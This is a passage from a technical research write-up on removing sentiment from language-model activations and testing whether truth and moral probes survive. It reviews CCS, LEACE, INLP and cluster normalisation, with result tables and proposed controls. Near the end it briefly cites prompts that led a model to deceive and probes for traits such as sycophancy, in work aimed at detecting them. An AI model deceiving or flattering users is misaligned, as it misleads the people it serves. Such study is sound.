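Among positive accounts, the more positive ones are more likely to be true, while among negative accounts they are more likely to be false. The blogger concluded that the probes were detecting the speakers' real feelings, not dishonesty as such.

If the four groups have the values 2, 1, −1 and −2 on a single coordinate, erasing sentiment deletes that coordinate and all the information about honesty with it. A probe trained on all four groups together would show almost none of this loss. The true and false accounts both average zero, so ordinary logistic regression cannot use the coordinate to distinguish them even before the erasure. Only the separate probes for positive and negative accounts would fall from perfect accuracy to chance.

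The result is weak evidence about factual truth. It comes from one unreviewed analysis of a small dataset, and word frequencies alone correctly classified 67% of the accounts. More importantly, the lies were about the speakers' feelings, so whether an account was true depended on sentiment. A factual claim such as "Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year" is true however anyone feels about it. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test pleasant and grim sentences separately as well as together.

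### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers who look for truth without truth labels have a similar problem with unwanted features, and one of their solutions resembles sentiment erasure. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses pairs of texts that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "Yes" or "No". It trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

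(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, and this term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Before training, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the probe could detect which word comes last.

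This formula doesn't refer to truth, and any feature that always differs between the two versions can reduce its value to zero. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes a theoretical result on this point: whatever loss a CCS probe achieves, some arbitrary probe can match it.

Farquhar and colleagues showed the practical consequences in 2023 by adding irrelevant features to the texts. In one experiment, they ended each pair with a random word, for example "banana" for half of the pairs and "shed" for the rest. CCS often learned to classify the random word instead of the answer. In another experiment, a fictional character, Alice, gave her opinion of a film review, and CCS often learned to classify her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

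CCS can use the random word, even though it is the same in both versions of a pair, because a model can represent the product of two features. Let w be 1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed", and let e be 1 for the "Yes" version and −1 for the "No" version. The product w × e always has opposite signs in the two versions, so a probe that uses it achieves a perfect loss. The probability this probe gives to the "Yes" version depends only on the random word. Subtracting the averages doesn't remove the product, because its average over the two words is already zero.

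Sentiment could take the place of the random word. If half the claims are pleasant and half are grim, CCS could find the product of sentiment and the final answer. It would then classify claims as pleasant or grim while appearing to find truth. LEACE wouldn't prevent this, because the product has no covariance with sentiment when "Yes" and "No" are balanced. The earlier worked example of truth and sentiment involves the same interaction, and it is a reason to refit the probe with truth labels.

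### Normalising each cluster separately

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to remove such features without knowing what they are. For each pair, they average the activations of the two versions, which cancels most of the difference due to the final answer. They then group similar pairs into clusters and subtract the averages within each cluster. If one cluster contains all the "banana" pairs, w × e has the same value in every "Yes" version there, so the subtraction removes it.

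They tested this on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

| Accuracy | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| CCS, Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The improvement shows that CCS can find the intended label after an unrelated feature is removed. It is modest evidence for the sentiment test, because a random word has almost nothing to do with truth, and a supervised probe reached 0.94 without removing anything. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker effects from Alice's opinion than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On ordinary true and false claims without added distractions, cluster normalisation made almost no difference.

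In VINC-S, a follow-up to CCS, EleutherAI similarly used LEACE to erase information about which version of a pair an activation came from and which paraphrase of the question it used. The best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 on questions that the model had been trained to answer wrongly in some contexts, compared with 0.63 for a simple difference between class averages. EleutherAI described all the effects as small. The comparison was between ways of finding the truth direction, so it doesn't isolate the effect of LEACE.

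### Why film reviews are a bad test of truth

The experiments with film reviews have another weakness for the purpose of separating truth from sentiment. Each text contains a review and a claim such as "the sentiment of this example is positive". Whether the claim is true depends on whether two sentiments match:

| | Claim says "positive" | Claim says "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| **Favourable review** | True | False |
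| **Unfavourable review** | False | True |

A claim here is true when the sentiment of its answer word matches the review's sentiment. If a researcher keeps only the claims that say "positive", truth and the review's sentiment are the same label, and erasing one erases the other. With equal numbers of "positive" and "negative" claims, truth is uncorrelated with either sentiment, so LEACE can leave it intact, but only if the model has already compared the review with the claim and represents the match as a separate feature. At a layer where the model represents only the two sentiments, a linear probe would not detect truth before or after erasure.

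Cluster normalisation is riskier because the clusters could divide favourable reviews from unfavourable ones instead of "banana" from "shed". Every "positive" claim about a favourable review is true, so subtracting the cluster's average would then remove the truth signal along with everything else the "positive" versions share. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the average of each pair contains no information related to the target, and that this assumption needs more investigation. That average can easily contain the review's sentiment, because both versions include the review.

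The crossed factual sentences about malaria and smallpox avoid this problem because their truth depends on facts about diseases and can't be worked out from any combination of pleasant and grim words.

### Removing truth directions one after another

Erasing sentiment from activations may remove a direction that also helps predict truth. Experiments that deliberately remove truth directions show how much damage this could do.

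In an informal replication of CCS posted online, the researcher trained 20 probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly from the first probe to the last. For the question-answering model UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92% to 91% after the first direction was removed. But removing the difference between the average activations of true and false texts reduced the accuracy of both CCS and a supervised probe to chance in a single step.

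These findings are consistent because a model can hold the same information in many entries of an activation vector. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). Each entry alone separates true from false, so deleting one leaves two that still do, but deleting the direction (1, 1, 1) removes all the truth information. Erasing sentiment is more like deleting one entry, unless sentiment and truth shift the activations in the same direction.

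*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the same contrast for whether a model's answer is correct:

| AUC for correctness | Before | After R-LACE | After 32 INLP passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |

R-LACE, which learns the most damaging projection, reduced correctness prediction to chance by removing one direction. INLP removed 32 directions, all chosen because they predicted correctness, and still left a substantial signal in the larger models. Removing 32 directions chosen to predict sentiment should normally leave more of the correctness signal. Overfitting probably explains part of INLP's inefficiency here, since its first GPT-2 classifier had an AUC of 1.00 on its training data, and some of the later directions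 may be mostly noise.

### What negation can and can't show

More studies have examined truth together with negation than with sentiment. A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated, which is easy to confuse with sentiment because "negative" can refer to either. For example, "Smallpox no longer kills anyone" is negated but pleasant, while "Malaria kills many young children" is affirmative but grim.

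Negation can reverse a truth probe. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B from affirmative statements alone. On new affirmative statements its AUROC was 0.981, but on negated ones it was 0.079, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. He then computed the difference between true and false statements separately for each polarity,

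t_A = true affirmative − false affirmative, and t_N = true negated − false negated,

and added the two together. This general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, so they point in partly opposite directions but still have something in common.

A researcher can calculate the same two differences for pleasant and grim sentences. If the cosine between them is close to 1, truth has much the same direction in both. If it is negative, as in the blog experiment, a probe trained mainly on one kind of sentence may fail on the other. Erasing sentiment with LEACE wouldn't fix this reversal, because LEACE removes the average difference between pleasant and grim sentences but leaves the change in the truth direction. The remedy is to train the truth probe on both kinds of sentence.

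Sentiment probably has a smaller effect than negation because making a sentence pleasant or grim doesn't reverse its claim. "The Sun is not a planet," by contrast, is true because it denies a false claim. A probe that only detects whether terms like "Sun" and "planet" belong together would therefore be wrong about every negated statement.

How much truth information survives also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that at layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Because the model may not yet have computed whether a sentence is true, a test in an early layer could find little truth information even if removing sentiment did not erase any.

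Even a probe trained on both polarities may not generalise. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested truth probes on 16 models with affirmative and negated statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. One probe, designed to separate truth from polarity, transferred poorly from one subject to another and often labelled statements about invented places and medicines as true or false.

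They also trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else and another to do the same for false statements. The two directions were not exact opposites in any of the three datasets, as they would be if truth were a single axis. Sentiment could therefore overlap more with the falsehood direction than with the truth direction. Comparing true and false statements separately with statements about invented things, before and after erasing sentiment, would show which direction had lost information.

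## How much moral information survives

A short search found no studies that erase sentiment from a language model's activations and then retrain a moral probe, though it may have missed recent work. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* erases labels from BERT's activations and probes again, but those labels are grammatical. The evidence about morality is therefore indirect, like the evidence about truth, and it is harder to interpret because right acts usually sound more positive than wrong ones.

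The choice of sentences settles much of the answer before anyone runs a model. As the previous section showed, a least-squares probe refitted after LEACE keeps a share 1 − ρ² of the variance it explained before, where ρ is the correlation between the scores of the moral probe and the sentiment probe. If both probes were perfect, ρ would equal the correlation between the moral and sentiment labels themselves:

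| Correlation between moral and sentiment labels | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the moral probe's explained variance that remains | 0% | 55% | 68% | 100% |

The three nonzero correlations come from sentences that Cho and colleagues wrote before and after they tried to separate morality from sentiment. On their original sentences, erasing sentiment would leave almost nothing for a moral probe to detect in any model. Their experiments also offer the most evidence on the more useful question of whether models have any moral information distinct from sentiment.

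### Morality crossed with grammar and price

Cho and colleagues tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value separate, and they call a failure to do so value entanglement. They started with 17 first-person actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, and wrote each one at four levels of grammatical error. People gave "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" an average of 8.66 for morality and −7.00 for grammar, on scales from −10 to 10. Morality and grammar varied almost independently across the 68 sentences, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the human ratings.

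A second set of 68 sentences combines the same actions with background objects at four price levels. For example, the narrator donates a kidney while the nurse wears a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

Many models mixed up moral, grammatical and economic value. Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings correlated at 0.48 with its moral ratings. It rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water projects, where "saving" should be "savings". Its price ratings correlated at 0.73 with morality and only 0.30 with the logarithm of the real price.

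The interference ran mostly in one direction. Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's and hardly depended on grammar. The interference also weakened when Cho and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before rating. The link between morality and grammar was no longer significant in any of the 11 models that had shown it, and the link between morality and price remained significant in only 4 of 19. Most of these models can therefore separate moral value from grammaticality and price when they reason first.

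### Flipping the moral direction

Cho and colleagues tested the morality vector described earlier, which is the average activation for 48 good actions minus the average for 48 bad ones. The positions of 464 other moral scenarios along this vector correlated with human ratings of those scenarios. Positions along it did not correlate with the sizes of animals, the temperatures of US states or the wetness of weather, so the vector doesn't simply pick up any scale. But none of these comparisons measures sentiment, so they provide little evidence about whether the vector reflects it.

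At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' positions along the morality vector had a correlation of 0.75 with their positions along a similar vector for grammar. To find out whether this overlap affected the ratings, the team first tried removing each activation's component along the morality vector. That had no reliable effect even on moral ratings, so they subtracted the component twice:

x′ = x − 2(x·u)u,

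where u is the morality vector scaled to length 1. A component of 3 becomes −3. They made this edit at one layer at a time, at every token.

In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the edit lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings also moved closer to people's. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B gave similar results. Something along the morality vector was evidently interfering with the other ratings.

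Unlike erasure, this edit can be undone by applying it a second time, so a linear probe refitted without regularisation would lose nothing. The result still suggests that moral information is redundant. If the model's moral judgements had depended only on this direction, reversing it should have made their correlation with people's ratings strongly negative, but the correlation stayed at 0.68. That redundancy would make moral information more likely to survive the removal of a sentiment direction on a crossed dataset.

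The 48 good actions are also more pleasant than the 48 bad ones, so flipping the vector flips both morality and sentiment. The edit therefore can't show which of the two caused the interference.

### Pleasant and unpleasant scenes with no moral content

Cho and colleagues therefore wrote 17 morally neutral scenes, from sinking into a hot bath to finding a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. They combined these with the same grammatical errors and priced objects. If sentiment caused the entanglement, the neutral scenes should produce it too.

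They compared 30 combinations of a model and a type of rating, all of which had shown entanglement with morality. The mean correlation was 0.28 for sentiment in the neutral scenes and 0.48 for morality in the moral ones. For grammar alone, the means were 0.18 and 0.37. Individual models varied a great deal:

| Correlation with | Grammar: sentiment | Grammar: morality | Price: sentiment | Price: morality |
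|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The gap between the averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correlation also depends on how widely the sentences vary in sentiment. Scenes such as hot baths and dead rats are probably milder than moral sentences about kidney donations and counterfeit cancer drugs. Suppose a model's ratings depend only on sentiment plus a fixed amount of noise, and the moral sentences give a correlation of 0.48. Scenes with half the spread of sentiment would then give 0.26, close to the average the team found.

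A narrower spread can't easily explain every row. For it alone to lower the correlation for Qwen2.5-72B's price ratings from 0.57 to 0.11, the spread of the neutral scenes would have to be only about a sixth that of the moral ones, so morality probably has its own effect in that model. But in Qwen2.5-7B, price ratings followed sentiment more closely than they followed morality, so sentiment could account for the whole effect on price.

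### Why adjusting for sentiment ratings is weaker than erasing sentiment

The neutral scenes test sentiment without morality. To test morality with less influence from sentiment, Cho and colleagues used the sentences mentioned earlier, which put good acts in unpleasant circumstances and bad acts in pleasant ones. In one, a market trader who has sold almost nothing runs after an old man to return an overpayment. In its counterpart, a trader who has sold out by noon keeps the overpayment. Claude Opus 4.8, which rated the sentences in place of people, gave both 5.0 for sentiment, but gave the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8.

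Sentiment and morality were still correlated (0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set), so the team also adjusted for the sentiment ratings statistically, using Qwen2.5-7B:

| Correlation between the model's ratings | Unadjusted | Adjusted for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Morality and grammar | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Morality and price | 0.45 | 0.46 |

They concluded that the entanglement reflects moral value and not general sentiment. The adjusted figures are partial correlations. If M is morality, G is grammar and S is sentiment, the partial correlation is

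(r_MG − r_MS × r_GS) / √((1 − r_MS²)(1 − r_GS²)).

It measures how closely M and G are related after subtracting from each what a straight line predicts from S.

A model with no separate moral information could produce much the same numbers. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B had only a general good–bad axis, which determined its moral ratings and also distorted its grammar ratings. Suppose also that Claude's sentiment ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with this axis. Sentiment would then be related to grammar only through the axis, so r_GS would be 0.57 × 0.38 = 0.22. The partial correlation would be 0.32, close to the observed 0.30. The same calculation for price gives 0.35. The observed 0.46 is higher, but with only 68 sentences the difference could easily be chance.

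Adjusting for the sentiment ratings fails here because it removes only what the ratings capture. The trader who returns the money has a miserable morning and then does something heartwarming. A single rating of 5.0 averages the two, but the model could represent both. LEACE would instead remove whatever in the model's activations linearly predicts the sentiment label, although a poor label would limit it too. Adjustment also happens after sentiment has influenced the model's answers, whereas an edit to the activations happens before the model answers or a new probe reads them.

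However, erasure doesn't solve the problem of correlated labels. Morality and sentiment overlap in these sentences, and statistics alone can't determine which of the two the shared part belongs to. Each set also describes only 17 scenarios, so a few unusual ones could change the result.

The neutral scenes could provide a better eraser. Morality doesn't vary in them, so an eraser fitted on them can't remove moral information just because sentiment and moral labels agree. A researcher could write several hundred such scenes, fit LEACE on them and apply it to the moral sentences. They could then check for remaining sentiment among right acts and wrong acts separately, and refit the moral probe. If sentiment was gone and the moral probe fell to chance, linear probes could find no moral information apart from what the model also uses to represent pleasant and unpleasant scenes with no moral content.

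### What six moral probes have in common

Another approach compares probes for different kinds of moral content. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* draws on Moral Foundations Theory from psychology, which divides morality into a few basic concerns. The study uses six: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each, it trains a probe on OLMo-2 1B to distinguish moral sentences from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic.

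All six probes reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, though each was tested on only 16 sentences. Their directions were distinct but related, with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.26. Six comparison probes, built in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammar, tense, number and topic, had a mean cosine of only 0.013. The author included them because any two probes that contrast striking text with bland text might also be related.

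The comparison rules out a component shared by all probes built this way, but not one that comes from emotion. All six moral concepts tend to be emotional, while only one of the six comparison concepts is, and there is no reason to expect a sentiment direction to resemble a tense direction. The author acknowledges that the common component could be "generic affective salience", meaning emotional charge of any kind. The comparison lacks a control for this, such as a set of probes that contrast emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones.

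Erasing sentiment would test this more directly. Six directions with a cosine of 0.26 between every pair can be modeled as sharing one component that makes up 26% of each direction's squared length. If that component were entirely sentiment, erasing sentiment should reduce the mean cosine to about zero. If sentiment made up half of the component's squared length, the cosine should fall to about 0.15, and if it made up none, the cosine should stay at 0.26. These predictions are approximate because probes refitted after erasure could also change direction for other reasons.

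Because the dataset includes neutral text, the eraser would need separate labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. Fitting it on sentences with no moral content would again keep it from removing moral information by accident.

Probe accuracy would be a poor measure of this experiment's outcome. Even if the common component disappeared, about three-quarters of each direction's squared length would remain, and the probes might still score close to 100%. And because these probes separate moral text from neutral text, high accuracy wouldn't show that the model can still distinguish right from wrong.

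### Checking the wording of moral sentences

A cheaper precaution is to measure sentiment in the sentences themselves. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used 1,325 short scenarios covering five moral foundations and ordinary social norms. They built a vector for each foundation and then scored the sentiment of the scenarios with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to 1 using a dictionary of emotional words and a few rules:

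| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Social norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean VADER score | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

Some foundations have higher VADER scores than the social norms and some have lower, so Yu and colleagues conclude that a single negative direction is unlikely to explain all their vectors. This is reasonable, but individual vectors could still depend on sentiment. For example, the VADER scores of the authority scenarios differ from those of the social norms by about one standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, VADER alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.76.

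VADER also measures only the tone of the words, so it could give a positive score to the earlier sentence about laughing as a boy is locked out in the snow. A word-based check is useful for rejecting bad sentences, but it can't replace erasing sentiment from the activations.

### Moral and sentiment probes during training

If models learned to represent morality before sentiment, moral probes could hardly depend on sentiment at first. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints from the early training of OLMo-2 1B. He also measured how well a simple classifier could do from the words alone:

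| Probe | Typical contrast | Accuracy from words alone | Training step when the probe reached 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | betrayed / greeted | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | excellent / terrible | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral context | lied to protect / lied to humiliate | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | correct / incorrect word order | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

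The moral-word probe succeeded first, but the order in which the probes succeeded matches how easily individual words separate each dataset. The model may just have learned to distinguish "betrayed" from "greeted" sooner than "excellent" from "terrible". The timing is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's representation of morality depends on sentiment.

The moral-context sentences are more useful because they contrast right with wrong while keeping the main verb the same. They are divided into four types, according to whether the moral difference depends on the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, using the model from the end of training. The probe averaged 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for a classifier based on words alone, so it was detecting something more general than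 particular words.

That general property could still be sentiment. "Protect" is more positive than "humiliate", and "safe" is more positive than "hurt", so a probe that tracked sentiment could also succeed on new words. But sometimes the morally better act is described with the more negative word. Giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one, although "hungry" is more negative than "wealthy". The probe scored at least 80% on every type it had not trained on, including the one with this example. If most sentences of that type are similar, the tone of single words can't explain the result, but the pleasantness of the event still could, since feeding a hungry person is a happy outcome.

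These 200 pairs would be a good starting point for the full sentiment test. A researcher would need to collect sentiment ratings for them and add pairs until right and wrong acts were equally pleasant on average. The researcher could then erase sentiment, refit the probe, and test it on a new type of sentence to see whether the general moral signal survives, along with the ability to classify familiar sentences.

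### Whether morality can be free of sentiment

Earlier researchers often treated the overlap between morality and sentiment as a good sign. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, 2020) classified words as virtuous or wicked by their distance from known moral words in an embedding space. They validated the method by comparing its output with human ratings of how pleasant thousands of words are. The correlations were 0.43 and 0.38 for embeddings from two collections of text. They expected morally repulsive ideas to be unpleasant, though they noted that "dessert" is pleasant without being moral.

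Xie and colleagues also used sentiment to select their examples of morally irrelevant words, choosing those with the most neutral pleasantness ratings. Their classifier could therefore have detected moral relevance partly by detecting emotion.

Schramowski and colleagues (2022) reported a "moral direction" in sentence embeddings, which ordered actions from what one should do to what one shouldn't. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, objected that a single scale from right to wrong hides the different values behind a judgement. When they grouped words from a moral dictionary by their ordinary sentence embeddings, two clusters fitted best. They took this as support for a distinction between dos and don'ts, but a split between positive and negative words could produce the same two clusters. They found clusters that matched specific moral values well only after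 training the embeddings with human moral labels.

Whether this overlap is a flaw depends on what moral judgement is. In the tradition of David Hume, judging an act wrong at least partly involves feeling disapproval. Immanuel Kant argued that reason can establish what is right without relying on feeling. If Hume's followers are correct, erasing all information about evaluative feeling from the activations would remove part of what the probe is meant to detect, and a fall in accuracy wouldn't mean that the original probe had used the wrong information.

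But people can disapprove of something without finding it unpleasant. The guests at the dinner paid for with stolen charity money could enjoy the food and still disapprove once they learned where the money came from. An eraser that targets the tone of the words or the pleasantness of the event could therefore leave disapproval in place, even if moral judgement depends on disapproval.

The difficulty is greater for theories that base morality on harm. If an act is right because of its effects on everyone's wellbeing, as utilitarians hold, the pleasantness of those effects is nearly the same as the moral label. Yu and colleagues describe a related psychological theory that most moral judgements come down to perceived harm to another person. Under either theory, erasing information about suffering removes part of what the probe is meant to detect.

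Psychologists also disagree about how feelings produce moral judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) summarises two influential accounts. Jonathan Haidt argues that quick emotional intuitions drive most judgements and that reasoning mainly justifies them afterwards. Joshua Greene describes a conflict between an emotional system and a deliberate one. Both accounts concern how people reach a verdict, and neither implies that a language model trained on people's writing must store the verdict and the emotion in the same place.

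To see how much emotion affects models' verdicts, Saim and Jiang added an emotion to descriptions of acts without changing the acts. In one example, the narrator feels either relief or sadness while cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet. Models generally rated acts as more acceptable when the added emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. The largest average shifts were 1.21 points up and 1.15 points down on a seven-point scale, both in Qwen3-8B. In a second dataset, the added emotion reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. Human raters showed no such systematic shifts, and larger models shifted less than smaller ones.

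Sentiment therefore influences some models' moral verdicts more than it does people's. Erasing the narrator's emotion might bring such a model's ratings closer to human ones, much as flipping the morality vector improved ratings of grammar and price. But the effect depends on more than whether the emotion is positive or negative. Remorse made acts seem more acceptable and relief made them seem less so, perhaps because remorse suggests the narrator has a conscience.

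These sentences would suit an eraser that removes the narrator's emotion, since each act appears with both positive and negative emotions. Such an eraser should leave information about harm intact, so a moral probe that still worked after erasure could be relying on how unpleasant the event was for the victim.

Wrongs that cause no distress would make a harder test. "I read my sister's diary while she was out, and she never knew" describes something most people consider wrong, while "I found my sister's diary open while she was out, and I closed it" does not. The two sentences have a similar tone, and nobody suffers in either. If a refitted probe could still separate hundreds of varied pairs like this after tone and pleasantness were erased, the model would have moral information beyond both. A follower of Hume could reply that the probe was detecting disapproval, and this test couldn't rule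 that out.

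## Controls needed before drawing a conclusion

The loss of sentiment is only one possible reason a truth or moral probe becomes less accurate after sentiment erasure, since almost any edit to the activations can do some damage. The controls below help to identify the cause. The easiest to run come first, because failing one can end the experiment early.

| Control | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
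| 1. Erase random directions, equal in number and variance to the sentiment directions | Blaming sentiment for damage that any edit would do |
| 2. Erase with shuffled sentiment labels | Blaming sentiment for an eraser that has fitted noise |
| 3. Erase an unrelated concept, such as tense | Blaming sentiment for the effect of removing any real feature of the text |
| 4. Score a frozen probe beside the refitted one | Confusing what the old probe used with what the activations contain |
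| 5. Test on a new dataset | Mistaking a quirk of one dataset for a property of the model |
| 6. Erase the target and test sentiment | Mistaking an estimation error for a one-way link |

### Random directions

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, ran the first control with refitted probes. They used activations from three models instructed to show or avoid seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour. Erasing the trait with LEACE lowered the average accuracy of new probes from 89.3% to 66.3%, while removing one random direction left it at 89.3%. Removing 20 directions with INLP lowered it to 66.9%, compared with 89.1% for 20 random directions. The loss therefore depended on which directions they removed. They fitted each eraser on only 120 examples, which may be why the probes stayed well above chance.

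Random control directions need to match the variance of the directions they are compared with, as well as their number. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains, k random directions in a space of d dimensions capture only about k/d of an activation's squared length, while a direction that is important for the model's computation may capture far more. *Refit the Probe* therefore also used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. No model lost more than 0.4% of its accuracy above chance when one of these was removed.

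Activations have close to average variance along nearly all directions drawn uniformly at random, so sampling until a high-variance direction turns up is impractical. A better way to get one is to subtract the activations of two sentences with the same truth and sentiment labels, because such differences tend to follow the directions in which activations vary most.

The comparison also needs enough random erasers. If a researcher compares the real eraser with 10 random ones, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, as *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out. With 19 random erasers the minimum is 0.05, and with 50 it is about 0.02.

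### Shuffled labels and unrelated concepts

One control repeats the whole procedure with the eraser fitted to shuffled sentiment labels, which carry no information about sentiment. If the truth probe still loses accuracy, the eraser is probably removing noise or too many dimensions.

Ordinary shuffling also breaks any correlation between sentiment and truth, so it can't reveal that the dataset is badly crossed. A variant can: shuffle the sentiment labels among the true sentences, then separately among the false ones. The new labels no longer describe sentiment, but they keep their correlation r with truth. If both labels are balanced and coded 1 and −1, then

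Cov(activations, shuffled sentiment) = r × Cov(activations, truth).

LEACE sets the left-hand side to zero. If r is not zero and there are enough sentences to estimate the covariance well, this removes all linear information about truth. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, erasing real sentiment left the truth probe at 66%, but erasing these meaningless labels would reduce a logistic regression probe to a constant guess. On a crossed dataset, r is zero and the edit should barely affect the truth probe.

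Researchers can also shuffle the target labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks, which give each word a random label to test whether a probe can succeed by memorising words. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) also probes a model with random initial weights. If a truth probe works equally well on an untrained model after sentiment erasure, it is probably using the words of the sentences rather than anything the model learned about truth.

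The third control erases a real feature of the text, such as tense, that is balanced against both truth and sentiment and is about as easy to probe as sentiment. This control is needed because erasing a real feature might do more damage than erasing random directions or directions found with shuffled labels. If erasing tense lowers the truth probe's performance as much as erasing sentiment does, the loss isn't specific to sentiment.

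### Frozen probes, new data and reverse erasure

On crossed data, a frozen probe that relied on sentiment should improve after erasure, because sentiment is unrelated to truth there and using it only adds errors. In the earlier example, a least-squares probe trained on the correlated sentences gives the sentiment coordinate about a third as much weight as the truth coordinate. On crossed sentences, it scores 94.7% before LEACE removes sentiment and 97.7% after. If a frozen probe's accuracy falls on crossed data, erasure has shifted its threshold or removed information about truth. Comparing AUROC instead of accuracy rules out a threshold shift as the cause.

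The refitted probe should do at least as well as the frozen one on new sentences of the same kind, because refitting could have produced the same weights. If it does worse, the likely causes are too few training sentences or too strong a penalty on large weights.

Refitting a probe also adds variation to its results. Jayabahu compared pairs of prompts that led a model to deceive at nearly the same rate. The AUROCs of refitted probes differed by a median of 0.335 within a pair, compared with 0.025 for a frozen probe. Refitting the truth probe on several different samples of sentences would show how much of a drop in its performance could come from refitting alone.

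The fifth control is to apply the original eraser to a new dataset and check whether sentiment is still readable before probing for truth. If it is, the eraser didn't transfer, and the truth score is weak evidence about the effect of erasing sentiment. A researcher can then fit a second eraser on the new dataset to test whether the original result holds there.

Reverse erasure with LEACE can't test whether truth depends on sentiment more than sentiment depends on truth. In the earlier formula for least-squares probes, ρ is the correlation between the two probes' scores, which is the same in both directions. Each probe therefore keeps the same share of its explained variance, 1 − ρ², when the other label is erased. If ρ² is 0.2, a truth probe's R² might fall from 0.73 to 0.58 and a sentiment probe's from 0.47 to 0.38, a loss of 20% each.

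A large difference between the losses suggests small samples, regularised probes or an eraser such as INLP, which may remove more directions for one label than for the other. To find a one-way effect, a researcher has to look at the model's own answers.

### Information a model has but doesn't use

If a truth probe still works after sentiment is removed, the activations contain information about truth, but the model doesn't necessarily rely on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can include leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test what the model uses, a researcher lets it continue from the activations with sentiment removed and measures how its output changes.

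Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a method based on this idea in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to remove grammatical information from the activations that BERT uses to predict words. Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | BERT after erasure | BERT after random erasure | BERT with labels restored |
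|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |

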